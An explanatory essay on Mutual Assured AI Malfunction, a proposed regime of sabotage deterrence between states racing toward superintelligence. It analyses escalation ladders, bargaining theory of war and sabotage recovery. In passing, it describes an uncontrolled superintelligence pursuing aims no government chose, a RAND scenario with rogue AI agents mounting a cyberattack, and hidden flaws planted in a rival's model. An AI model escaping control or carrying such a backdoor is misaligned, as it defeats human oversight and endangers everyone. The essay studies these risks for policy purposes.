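# Would mutual AI sabotage deterrence keep power divided among several states?

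## The proposal for mutual AI sabotage and three ways it could end

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that compete in artificial intelligence. A state would be discouraged from seeking sole control of a vastly superhuman AI because it would have to expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) set out the idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data. MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but it relies on stopping a project in advance rather than on retaliating after an attack.

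The proposal came as talk of an AI race was growing. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Hendrycks and his co-authors argued that rivals would not tolerate such a programme.

MAIM is the best-known version of sabotage deterrence, a wider class of regimes in which the threat of disabling a rival's AI project restrains that rival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime, called "Threat of Sabotage", and lists its requirements. States must communicate which activities would trigger sabotage (their red lines) and be able to detect when a rival crosses one. The threatening state must be able and willing to sabotage the rival's work. Security at the main AI projects must also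 be tight enough to keep the technology from non-state groups but loose enough for rival governments to watch progress and interfere with it.

### Why a rival's superintelligence is a threat either way

Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for MAIM begins with the claim that rival states have reason to fear such a system whether or not its makers can control it.

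*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the original paper, describes a state with sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers. That state could design missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than anyone else could copy or counter them. In this account, the pace of invention matters more than any particular weapon. It could give the state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could mount serious resistance. Assurances of peaceful intent would not help much, because the state could break its promises once it had that lead.

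If the developers lose control of the system, it may pursue aims that no government chose, and the harm would extend beyond the country that built it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even that country's allies would have cause for alarm.

A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has the same two-sided structure. In simplified notation, let *p* be the probability that the leading state keeps control of its AI, *S* the value of the outcome to the trailing state if it does, and *D* the damage if it does not. The trailing state can then expect

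*pS* − (1 − *p*)*D*.

The model sets *S* at about zero because it assumes the leading state will dominate the trailing state in every domain. The trailing state's payoff is then −(1 − *p*)*D*, which is never positive. Better safety work in the leading state raises *p*, which benefits everyone by making ruin less likely, but at best it brings the trailing state's payoff up to zero. That is still a heavy loss for a government that is sovereign today. A leading state therefore cannot calm its rivals just by showing that its AI is safe. It would also have to persuade them that *S* is well above zero.

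Whether *S* is near zero is disputed. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that superintelligence brings world domination only if the most advanced state becomes far more powerful than everyone else, and they doubt that it will. The United States and China seemed to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become very large if one side automated AI research first.

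They call that event an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which each generation of AIs designs the next. They distinguish it from AI-assisted research, where the tools speed up work that people still direct. The distinction matters because an intelligence recursion is the red line they propose, but it is getting harder to draw. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues were describing the "crucial role" of AI coding agents in building AI and suggesting that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle were arguably already visible.

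A recursion is the most likely route to a decisive lead. It is also a likely route to losing control, because humans would supervise little of it. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. If so, rivals would have time to notice and act.

### The escalation ladder

What they might do runs from the barely hostile to open war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the options as a ladder with five kinds of action:

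- espionage, to learn what a rival's project is doing and how far along it is;
- covert sabotage, which degrades the project while hiding the cause;
- overt cyberattacks, whose effects the victim can plainly see;
- physical attacks on data centres and the infrastructure around them;
- broader hostilities, in which the attacker threatens things of value that have nothing to do with AI.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney (2025) extends the top of the ladder to nuclear use and judges the severe actions far less likely than the mild ones. Starting low also lets a government show its rival which activity it objects to, and that it is willing to go further, while both sides still have time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize this signaling. They argue that states need no precise red line in advance, because they can use early, limited attacks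 to show a rival that it has crossed one.

They also hold that MAIM can work without attribution. If a training run fails and its owner never learns who sabotaged it, the owner has still lost the run, and the prospect of further losses may discourage another attempt. A threat to punish, by contrast, works only if the victim can identify the culprit and hit back.

### A prediction and a recommendation

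*Superintelligence Strategy* claims both that states will behave this way and that they should maintain the resulting regime and make it more stable. Critics and defenders have often treated these descriptive and normative claims as one.

The March 2025 paper makes the stronger descriptive claim, that MAIM is already the default condition between AI powers because their projects are so easy to disrupt. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in Time, more cautiously predicts that MAIM will "become the default regime" as nations wake up to the danger. That prediction could prove wrong if a government fails to notice the danger. The present vulnerability of data centres is better evidence that states could sabotage each other's projects than that they would.

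Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a programme. Physical strikes would pit the United States and China, both nuclear powers, against each other over an activity that looks harmless from outside. Yet they do not rule out such strikes. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again to prevent a rival's decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AIs were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The prediction is therefore strongest late in the race, when the evidence is plain, and weakest early on, when sabotage would be easiest and least dangerous.

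Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states discuss their red lines, make their escalation ladders clear, and build up means of verification. They also want states to avoid hardening AI projects (burying, dispersing or heavily securing them) in ways that rivals would read as preparation for a dash to dominance. They complain that much criticism of MAIM is really criticism of the race to superintelligence. In their view, false alarms and sudden jumps in capability would push states toward conflict even without a written doctrine, and the doctrine is supposed to make that less likely.

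This reply is fair, but it does not settle whether a state should want the regime. To address that question, Delaney considers three outcomes. Sabotage may escalate into a war between the United States and China, possibly a nuclear one. Deterrence may succeed and produce a long joint slowdown. Or China may never sabotage US projects, and the United States races ahead alone. Delaney values the successful outcome as the chance of solving alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the two countries share. The value of the solo race is the chance of solving alignment without that time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States dominates.

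To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose that nuclear war has a value of zero, that a shared future and an American one are equally good, and that the chance of solving alignment is 70% with a slowdown and 50% without. If *q* is the chance that the sabotage dynamic ends in war, the regime is worth having when (1 − *q*) × 0.7 exceeds 0.5, so *q* must be below about 29%. The acceptable risk of war is higher for someone who prefers a shared future and lower for someone who prefers American dominance. The case for MAIM therefore depends partly on whether the future would stay shared, which a slowdown alone does not guarantee.

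### Delaney's three premises

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also quantified the descriptive claim. The analysis treats the United States as the leading state and China as the one threatening sabotage, though the same logic would apply to other pairs of states. Russia may have even more reason than China to attack, since it has little hope of competing in AI by other means.

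The argument rests on three premises:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney takes this to mean that the Communist Party falls or that China ceases to be a great power. Credence: about 70%.
2. Given that expectation, China will take sabotage actions that set American AI back by at least six months. Credence: about 60%.
3. Given both, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Credence: about 60%.

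The first premise is about what Chinese leaders believe, and it depends on how fast AI progresses. If progress is too fast, they may not see the danger before it is too late. If it is too slow, a decisive American lead may never appear, leaving them nothing to fear. A takeoff over months to years falls in between. Delaney also notes that many influential people in China doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence at all. Gunitsky (2026), in *We’re all going to die?*, reports that China's state security minister has since written, in September 2026, of serious risks from American AI to Chinese infrastructure. This shows alarm at a high level, but the premise requires Chinese leaders to fear losing their sovereignty, and they could worry about infrastructure without expecting that.

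On the second premise, the main reason to expect sabotage is a commitment problem. Washington might sincerely promise never to use a decisive advantage against Beijing, but it could do little beforehand to bind itself afterwards. The problem might be less severe if coercing China would hurt even a dominant United States, which could then prefer trade to confrontation. China might also hold back from sabotage because it fears escalation and has an easier option. It could try to follow closely behind, through its own research or theft, so that no decisive gap opens.

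The third premise depends on American priorities. Delaney thinks the US public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. The premise fails if the US government thinks the threats are a bluff, if hawks treat restraint as surrender, or if American projects can continue despite the attacks.

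Multiplying the credences gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or roughly a one-in-four chance that the dynamic slows AI development by at least six months. Delaney describes the premises as largely independent, but multiplying them does not require independence because the second and third credences are already conditional on the premises before them. The result is sensitive to these estimates, rising to 39% if each credence is ten percentage points higher and falling to 15% if each is ten points lower.

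The second premise already includes a six-month setback, so the chance of that setback alone is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is better read as the chance that China does this damage and the United States then backs down. In the remaining 17% or so, China inflicts the delay and the United States does not back down, which includes some of the most dangerous cases. The premises also leave no obvious place for pure deterrence, where the threat alone dissuades the United States and China never attacks. Delaney allows, however, that the United States might choose not to race, or at least not visibly, if it foresaw all this.

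Delaney separately asks whether a MAIM regime, once established, would be stable enough to last for years or decades, or whether some country would attempt a breakout, a secret or rapid move to a decisive lead. The essay's answer depends mostly on verification, because a state that cannot check on its rivals will feel pressure to defect first. A regime must come into being before it can last for decades, so on these figures the probability of a lasting regime is at most about one in four, and presumably a good deal lower.

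### Survival, shares and the three end states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades", and intend it to give way to a safer arrangement. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off destabilising AI projects for "some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify.

If the standoff outlasted those hopes, it could be stable in more than one sense. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) distinguish two in their game-theoretic study of the balance of power. They call an international system stable when no state faces the loss of its sovereignty. It has resource stability when the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies grow faster than others.

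Survival stability, which means that no major state is conquered or made powerless, closely matches their system stability. Share stability is stricter than their resource stability. It requires each state's share of the world's economic, military and AI capacity to stay roughly constant, and a large change from any cause violates it.

A simple example shows how the two differ. Two states begin with 60 and 40 units of output. Neither attacks the other or attempts a breakout, but the leading state makes better use of permitted AI, so its economy grows by 10% a year and the trailing state's by 5%.

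| Year | Leading state's output | Trailing state's output | Trailing state's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| 20 | 404 | 106 | 21% |
| 40 | 2,716 | 282 | 9% |

After forty years the trailing state is seven times richer than it was and still sovereign, but its share has fallen from two-fifths to less than a tenth. The regime has kept survival stability and lost share stability. It even meets the 1989 definition of resource stability, since the shares changed only through unequal growth. Survival stability is not assured in the last row of the table either, because a state with ten times its rival's output may in time be able to buy a decisive advantage without having to seize it.

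With these terms, the three possible ends of a long sabotage standoff can be told apart by what an observer would see.

**Shares preserved.** In this outcome, a trailing state that held 30% of world capacity when mutual sabotage deterrence began still holds about 30% several decades later. No major state has lost its independence. Attacks on AI projects are rare because the projects stay within limits that rivals tolerate, and the leader's advantage in AI capability does not keep growing.

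**Dominance is delayed** if sabotage, or the fear of it, slows the leading state for a time but one state still gains a decisive strategic advantage. That state may gain it suddenly, through a breakout, or gradually, along the path in the table. The other states then keep only the influence that the dominant state allows them. The delay is harder to observe than the dominance, because nobody can see how fast AI would have progressed without sabotage. An analyst would have to estimate the delay from the pace of progress before the interference began.

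The distinguishing feature of a **precarious standoff** is a risk of war or breakout that stays high year after year, even if neither has happened yet. No state dominates. Governments keep probing and sabotaging each other's projects, argue over what counts as a violation, and hide or harden their most important work. Each state's share of power may hold steady or drift.

A precarious standoff can turn into either of the other two outcomes, or into a war that ends the regime. The three outcomes would be hard to tell apart in the early years, and even a decade of steady shares with no dominant state would be consistent with all of them. Better clues at that point would be whether the capability gap was widening or narrowing, how much AI work states had moved out of each other's reach, and whether attacks were becoming rarer or more severe.

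## Why a division of power depends on the threat behind it

For shares of power to stay constant over decades, a leading state must keep leaving its rivals as much as they hold now, even if it grows able to take more. The bargaining theory of war explains when a state would do that. The theory treats fighting as a wasteful way of dividing something, and it starts from the puzzle of why wars recur when both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war would produce and keep what the fighting would destroy. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) put this puzzle at the centre of the subject.

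In Fearon's illustration, two players are dividing $100. They can agree on a split or fight, at a cost of $20 each, for an even chance of the whole sum. A fight is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player. Neither will accept less than that, but both would prefer any split between $31 and $69 to fighting. What each side can keep in peace therefore depends on its chance of winning a war. If one player's chance fell to 10%, that player could keep no more than $30, because the other would expect $70 from a fight.

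Because both sides lose something by fighting, such a range always exists, and a theory of war has to explain why states fight anyway. Fearon finds two convincing reasons. First, states hide their strength and resolve, and have reason to bluff about both, so they may misjudge what the other side will accept. Second, they may see a deal that suits both but be unable to rely on it because one of them will later have reason to break it, which is known as the commitment problem.

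Some disputes seem to arise instead because the prize can't be divided, and sole control of superintelligence looks like such a prize. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that these disputes are commitment problems too. Two states could avoid the destruction of a war by drawing lots for the prize, with the same odds a war would give them. They don't, because neither can trust the other to honour the result if it loses.

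### Why a rising state's promise is not enough

Delaney expects sabotage mainly because Washington could not make a binding promise in advance, and any rising state has the same problem. Once it is stronger, it can demand new terms, and its weakened rival will do better to accept them than to fight. The trailing state can foresee this, so it does not trust any promise to last beyond the shift in power, and it weighs fighting now against the poor terms it will get later.

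In Fearon's account, the trailing state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. Knowing more about the rival does not help. Powell points to Britain in 1939, where growing certainty about Hitler's aims made war more likely. The clearer red lines and better verification that MAIM's advocates look to can therefore prevent wars caused by misjudgement, but they cannot stop a state from attacking because it has accurately forecast its rival's growth.

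Fearon's main historical case is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have gained by promising not to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise later. Fearon doubts that Germany's fear caused the war by itself, but it made German leaders more willing to risk one. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* argues more broadly that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether two states in a given crisis fight is close to random. A commitment problem is therefore better read as raising the risk of war than as predicting it.

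### A worked case

Two states divide a pie worth 1 each year. A pie next year counts for 0.9 of a pie today (the discount factor), so the whole stream is worth 10. A fight destroys 20% of the pie for good and gives the rest to the winner. A trailing state with a 0.40 chance of winning now values fighting at

0.40 × 0.8 × 10 = 3.2.

The leading state's AI programme threatens to cut that chance from next year on. To keep the peace, the leading state can offer the trailing state this year's entire pie, worth 1. From next year the leading state dictates terms, as the rising state does in Fearon's model, and leaves the trailing state just enough to keep it from fighting.

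If the trailing state's chance of winning will fall to 0.05 next year, a fight then will be worth only 0.4 to it. The best peaceful offer is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.36, less than half of the 3.2 it expects from fighting now, so it strikes now. If its chance will fall only to 0.35, the best offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.52, so it does not strike. The break-even chance is about 0.31. No real government could hand over a whole year's pie, and if the leading state could offer only half of it, the break-even chance would rise to about 0.38.

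Powell's own condition is more forgiving. It asks for the most that a leading state could credibly promise, which is everything beyond what it could secure for itself by fighting. Let *B* be the value of the whole stream, *L* and *T* what the leading and trailing states could each secure by fighting now, and *L*′ what the leading state could secure by fighting next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, war is certain if

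0.9*L*′ − *L* > *B* − (*L* + *T*).

The left side measures the shift in power. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the amount a fight would waste. Here *B* is 10, *L* is 4.8 and *T* is 3.2, so the surplus is 2. A fall to 0.05 raises *L*′ to 7.6 and the left side to 2.04, slightly more than the surplus. War is then certain, because the most generous credible offer is worth 3.16 and fighting is worth 3.2. A fall to 0.10 would still allow a deal.

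The two calculations differ in who gets the surplus after the shift. The trailing state strikes if it expects its chance of winning to fall below the figure shown in the table.

| Share of the pie a fight destroys | Value of fighting now | Break-even chance if the leading state dictates later terms | Break-even chance if it concedes all it credibly can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
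| 5% | 3.8 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Both break-even points are higher when fighting destroys less, and the last column shows why. The leading state keeps the peace by sharing what a fight would have destroyed. If that is a fifth of everything, a leading state willing to share it can satisfy a rival that faces almost total decline. If it is a twentieth, the leading state has little to share, and the rival strikes over a much smaller loss. For very patient states, Powell's condition reduces to the rule that war is certain if the fall in the rival's chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the pie that survives a fight, exceeds the fraction destroyed. A fall of more than 25 percentage points is therefore enough if a fight destroys 20% of the pie, and a fall of just over 5 points is enough if it destroys 5%.

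Sabotage that does little harm to the states involved therefore makes peace more sensitive to shifts in power, which is a problem for a scheme in which states would choose cyberattacks over missiles. This inference is uncertain, though, because the model assumes that a fight settles the whole dispute, and a cyberattack on a training run settles very little of it. The 5% figure applies only if the whole contest, including any retaliation, does little harm.

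The speed of the fall matters as well as its size. Even when the leading state dictates terms, the same fall from 0.40 to 0.05 can pass without a fight if it comes in four yearly steps, for example to 0.31, 0.21, 0.10 and then 0.05. Each step is small enough that the leading state can compensate the trailing state for not fighting. The trailing state keeps its independence and gets nearly the whole pie for three years, 44% in the fourth, and 4% a year after that.

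### How the sabotage threat holds shares in place

If the trailing state has a 0.40 chance of winning a war, it can hold between 32% and 52% of the pie in peace. It would fight for more if it had less than 32%, and its rival would fight rather than leave it more than 52%. If its chance of winning falls to 0.05, the range falls to between 4% and 24%. A state that holds 40% today could not keep that share after such a drop in its chance of winning, even if both sides bargained skilfully and the leading state's assurances were sincere.

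Sabotage deterrence keeps the 40% from falling. It does not solve the commitment problem, but it prevents the leading state from gaining the strength that would make its promises worthless. The trailing state does not have to trust its rival as long as it can stop the rival's project.

The shares therefore last only as long as the threat does. If the leading state buries its data centres, or the trailing state loses its access to them, the trailing state's odds begin to fall and it again faces the choice between 3.2 and 1.36. If the trailing state knows in advance when it will lose the threat, the model predicts war just before that date. When the leading state gives it the minimum of 32% each year, waiting and fighting later is worth the same 3.2 as fighting now, so the trailing state loses nothing by waiting as long as it strikes while it still can.

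In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) favour deterrence because it slows both sides down, but they see a similar danger. If AI projects came to resist cyberattack and covert sabotage, they warn, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. How long this kind of peace can last therefore depends on how long the projects stay vulnerable, which is largely a technical question.

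Carrying out the threat may not resolve the conflict either. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves a commitment problem unless one side is eliminated. The objection is especially strong for sabotage, because a leading state that is set back a year can rebuild, and the trailing state then faces the same choice again.

A standoff that lasts for decades must also cost the states less than a war would. Powell describes how this can lead to war even without a shift in power. States must spend money every year to deter an attack on the status quo, and if the two together spend more on this than a fight would destroy, at least one of them prefers to fight. Two very patient states could spend up to 20% of the benefits they divide on their standoff if a war would destroy 20% of those benefits, but only 5% if a war would destroy 5%. Powell cites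 a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanent readiness against the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. The United States bore the cost and did not attack. For a sabotage standoff, the total would include constant spying and constant work to keep attack methods current. It would arguably also include the benefits of advanced AI that both sides forgo, which could grow every year.

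### The leading state's choice

The leading state would give up more than any other if the current division of power were frozen. Wildeford and Delaney write that accepting MAIM would mean "locking in the current balance of power" and giving up the chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic. They think the United States might refuse. It could threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its AI projects and conceal their progress. They admit this is risky, but doubt it is clearly riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

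In the worked case, the leading state can expect to gain by refusing a freeze and racing. If the shares freeze on its best terms, it keeps 68% of the pie each year, worth 6.8 in all. If it races and the trailing state does nothing, it gets 68% this year and 96% from then on, worth 9.32. If it races and the trailing state fights, its 0.60 chance of winning is worth 4.8. Racing therefore has the higher expected value unless the chance of a fight exceeds about 56%. A government that thinks the threat is probably a bluff will race, even though an actual fight would leave it much worse off than the freeze.

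The main reply is that a war over dominance could destroy far more than a fifth of what the states are competing for. If a fight would leave the leading state with nothing, racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of a fight passes 27%. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that a preventive war with a rival of similar strength would probably be extremely damaging for the United States even if it stood a good chance of winning. They add that at points in the Cold War the United States deliberately shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. Delaney argues that a future in which both countries survive as major powers could still satisfy most American objectives.

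One weakness of this reply is that a war that ruined the leading state would probably ruin the trailing state too, which makes the trailing state's threat to start it harder to believe. Making war more damaging gives the leading state more reason to hold back, but it also makes that state more confident that its rival won't start one.

The danger of losing control of the AI has no such side effect. Suppose racing carries a 20% chance that the leading state loses everything to a system it cannot control. Racing is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of a fight passes about 28%, even if a fight destroys only the original fifth. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a formal model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*,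 likewise finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the scale of a possible disaster can deter a nuclear first strike but not an AI race. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives. Leaving aside the cost of the attack itself, a first strike makes sense only if the prize exceeds *D*(1 − π)/π, where *D* is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If that chance is one in ten, the prize must be worth more than nine times the damage. In the AI race, a state that waits does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, because its rival goes ahead regardless, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision. Mutual sabotage could change this. If each side can stop the other, a leading state that holds back can expect the whole race to slow,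 which makes catastrophe somewhat less likely.

There are also doubts about what the winner would gain from the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI at human level. An article from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the winner will not rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that if AGI undermines nuclear deterrence, it gravely endangers international security whoever wins.

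Fearon's theory even gives a rising state a reason to limit itself, because it may avoid an attack by giving away or capping the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory would sometimes let its rivals make matching gains, so that they had less reason to fight. A cap on AI training might serve the same purpose today, if rivals could check it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled forces its adversaries build, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace.

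### Factions, unknown odds and third states

The worked case treats each state as a single decision-maker, but Powell shows that a governing party can prefer a fight even when its country as a whole would prefer peace. Suppose the party governing the leading state has a 50% chance of keeping power in peacetime and an 80% chance after winning a fight, and that it must pass at least a fifth of the country's resources to its domestic opponents. If the leading state has a 0.60 chance of victory and a fight would destroy 20% of the pie, some divisions still suit both that party and the rival state. If a fight would destroy only 5%, no division suits both.

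The gap between a state and its decision-makers is even wider in AI, because private companies run the main American projects. Delaney expects Washington to take more control if China begins sabotage, which would make the United States more like the single actor in the model. Patell and Guest observe that a rival may treat the companies as an arm of the state anyway. Chinese military researchers made that connection about Google DeepMind after its AlphaGo system reached superhuman skill at the board game Go.

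The model also assumes that both sides know today's odds and next year's. In reality a trailing state would be guessing, but it does not need to be sure before it strikes. On the dictated terms above, it strikes if it sees more than a 27% chance that its odds will drop to 0.05, even if it expects them to stay the same otherwise. Disagreement about today's odds can be just as dangerous. In Fearon's example, if both players feel certain of winning, each values a fight at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. Rendall and colleagues think AI makes such disagreement more likely, because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and because a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already penetrated its systems.

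In a later chapter on AI, Fearon doubts that the odds will collapse. He argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI is unlikely to end any major power's vulnerability to nuclear attack. A state that can still destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, whatever its rival's advantages on the battlefield. If that is right, the trailing state's position is closer to the 0.35 case than to the 0.05 case, and it needs sabotage less to protect its independence. But in the same volume Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects 0.05 will act as if that were true. Patell and Guest are somewhat hopeful about the effects of uncertainty. They suggest that modest reassurance may be enough to keep the peace if a rival is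 unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether the United States would use it.

Having more than two states makes the leading state's position harder, because it has to satisfy every rival capable of sabotage, and a single dissatisfied one can start a fight. The trailing states also have trouble acting, since each would prefer that another bear the burden and danger of an attack. A freeze between the two strongest states does not hold back a third, whose rise would shift the odds for both.

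## Does sabotage stop an AI programme or only delay it?

If the trailing state can stop the leading state's AI project, and stop it again each time it restarts, the current division of power can last as long as the attacks remain possible. If each attack delays the project by only a few months, the leading state still gets its decisive advantage eventually. The trailing state would then lose power unless it used the extra time to catch up or negotiate.

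### How much delay would preserve parity

Suppose the leading state needs 36 more months to reach a decisive level of AI and the trailing state needs 48. If sabotage cuts a state's monthly progress by 25%, its remaining time is the original time divided by 0.75.

| Progress the leading state loses | Progress the trailing state loses | Leading state arrives (months) | Trailing state arrives (months) | Gap (months) |
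|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| 25% | 0% | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 48 | 64 | 16 |
| 44% | 25% | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 72 | 96 | 24 |

Sabotage can produce a tie if only the trailing state carries it out. If both states sabotage each other equally, the leader still becomes dominant, but later, and the gap between them lengthens. To draw level, the trailing state has to do more damage than it suffers. If it loses 25% of its own progress, it must cut its rival's progress by about 44%.

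The longer gap does not always give the leading state a bigger advantage. At three-quarters speed, 16 months of work equals 12 months of undisturbed work, so the trailing state is no further behind in research than before. The four extra months help the leading state if its new AI lets it block the attacks, because it can then work at full speed for 16 months before its rival reaches the same point.

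With the six-month setback in Delaney's second premise, the leading state in this example would reach the threshold after 42 months, still six months ahead.

Holding the leading state back for decades is much harder. For 36 months of work to take 20 years, the state would have to progress at 15% of its normal pace, so sabotage alone would have to destroy 85% of its progress every year. Weaker sabotage can preserve each state's share of power for that long only if the threat of it also persuades the leading state not to attempt the work.

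### Why an AI project can recover

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do anything like that much damage. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence.) He argues that developers will probably notice interference because they track a model's performance closely during training. They also save copies of the model as they go, and can resume from the last sound copy.

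The loss is then roughly the time between the damage and its discovery. If developers took six weeks to notice that an attacker had corrupted a training run, they would lose about six weeks of training. Two such losses a year would add up to 23% of the year, close to the 25% in the table but far below 85%.

Destroyed hardware takes longer to replace, but an attacker will struggle to destroy enough of it. Abecassis points to Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant. It probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. That figure measures damage rather than delay, but it suggests that even a famous act of sabotage can miss most of its targets. A cyberattack on a country's AI hardware could also fall short, because the hardware may be of several makes and belong to several companies, and an operator who spots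 the attack can cut the power before it spreads. Missiles would also struggle to destroy enough hardware, and a rival may doubt that anyone would dare to fire them.

Delaney gives some reasons to expect more lasting harm. Computing power is now very centralised, and spending time and money to defend it might let a rival catch up. An attacker might also plant a hidden flaw in a model, or just claim to have done so. The leading state would then have a working model that it did not trust with military tasks. Restoring a saved copy would help little if nobody knew which copies were clean. Such sabotage could keep a state from using its AI for dominance, even without slowing its research, at least until the developers found the flaw or trained a new model that they trusted.

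### Evidence from tabletop exercises

Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which the United States and China compete to build advanced AI. The two sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both projects slowed but continued, which Abecassis calls stable. In the games Abecassis had seen by April 2025, AI development continued despite cyberattacks, unrestricted espionage and even missile strikes.

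Abecassis admits that this is a limited sample. The result is also less reassuring than "stable" makes it sound, because if two projects lose progress at about the same rate, the leading state is still on course to arrive first.

The format of these games limits what anyone can learn from them about delay. Intelligence Rising, which has a similar name to the first of the two games but may be a separate exercise, shows roughly how they work. Typically four teams play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and a session lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years, emphasises that races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial to reducing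 catastrophic risk.

In any game of this kind, the rules or the facilitator must decide how far an attack sets a project back. If neither side halts the other, the result may therefore reflect the organisers' opinion of sabotage more than anything the players discovered. An afternoon's game also cannot test whether governments would keep up their attacks for twenty years.

Participants in RAND's Day After AGI exercises play senior US officials who advise the president during a crisis, and there is no race to win. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a scenario, run four times, in which rogue AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A victim of covert sabotage could similarly misidentify the attacker and retaliate against the wrong country. But the exercise provides no evidence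 about how long sabotage would delay an AI project.

### Denial and punishment

A state can deter a rival by denial, which means persuading the rival that its plan will fail, or by punishment, which means persuading it that it will end up worse off even if the plan succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is denial, and attacking a rival's economy or armed forces in response to that project is punishment. MAIM relies mainly on denial, but the broader hostilities at the top of its escalation ladder are punishment.

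Strategists often regard deterrence by denial as more stable than deterrence by punishment and less likely to escalate. But Abecassis argues that denial may not deter a determined state unless failure is close to certain, and that the prospect of delay is too weak a deterrent when success could bring world dominance.

The worked case in the previous section shows how small. Freezing the division of power was worth 6.8 to the leading state, and racing without opposition was worth 9.32. Suppose that sabotage delays the leading state's dominance by *n* years, and that it keeps its present 68% of the pie in the meantime. Racing is then worth

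6.8 + 2.52 × 0.9ⁿ.

A one-year delay reduces the value of racing from 9.32 to 9.07, a five-year delay to 8.29, and a ten-year delay to 7.68. Each year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining gain over the freeze, so if racing has no other downside, no finite delay makes it worse than the freeze. The result changes if the trailing state uses the delay to catch up, because the leading state may then never get the prize.

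Iskander Rehman of RAND and several colleagues make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it halts voluntarily or suffers a successful attack, so the threat of attack gives it little reason to halt. This leaves out the money and effort that the state spends before the attack, but it does explain why a government might continue its programme and risk being attacked.

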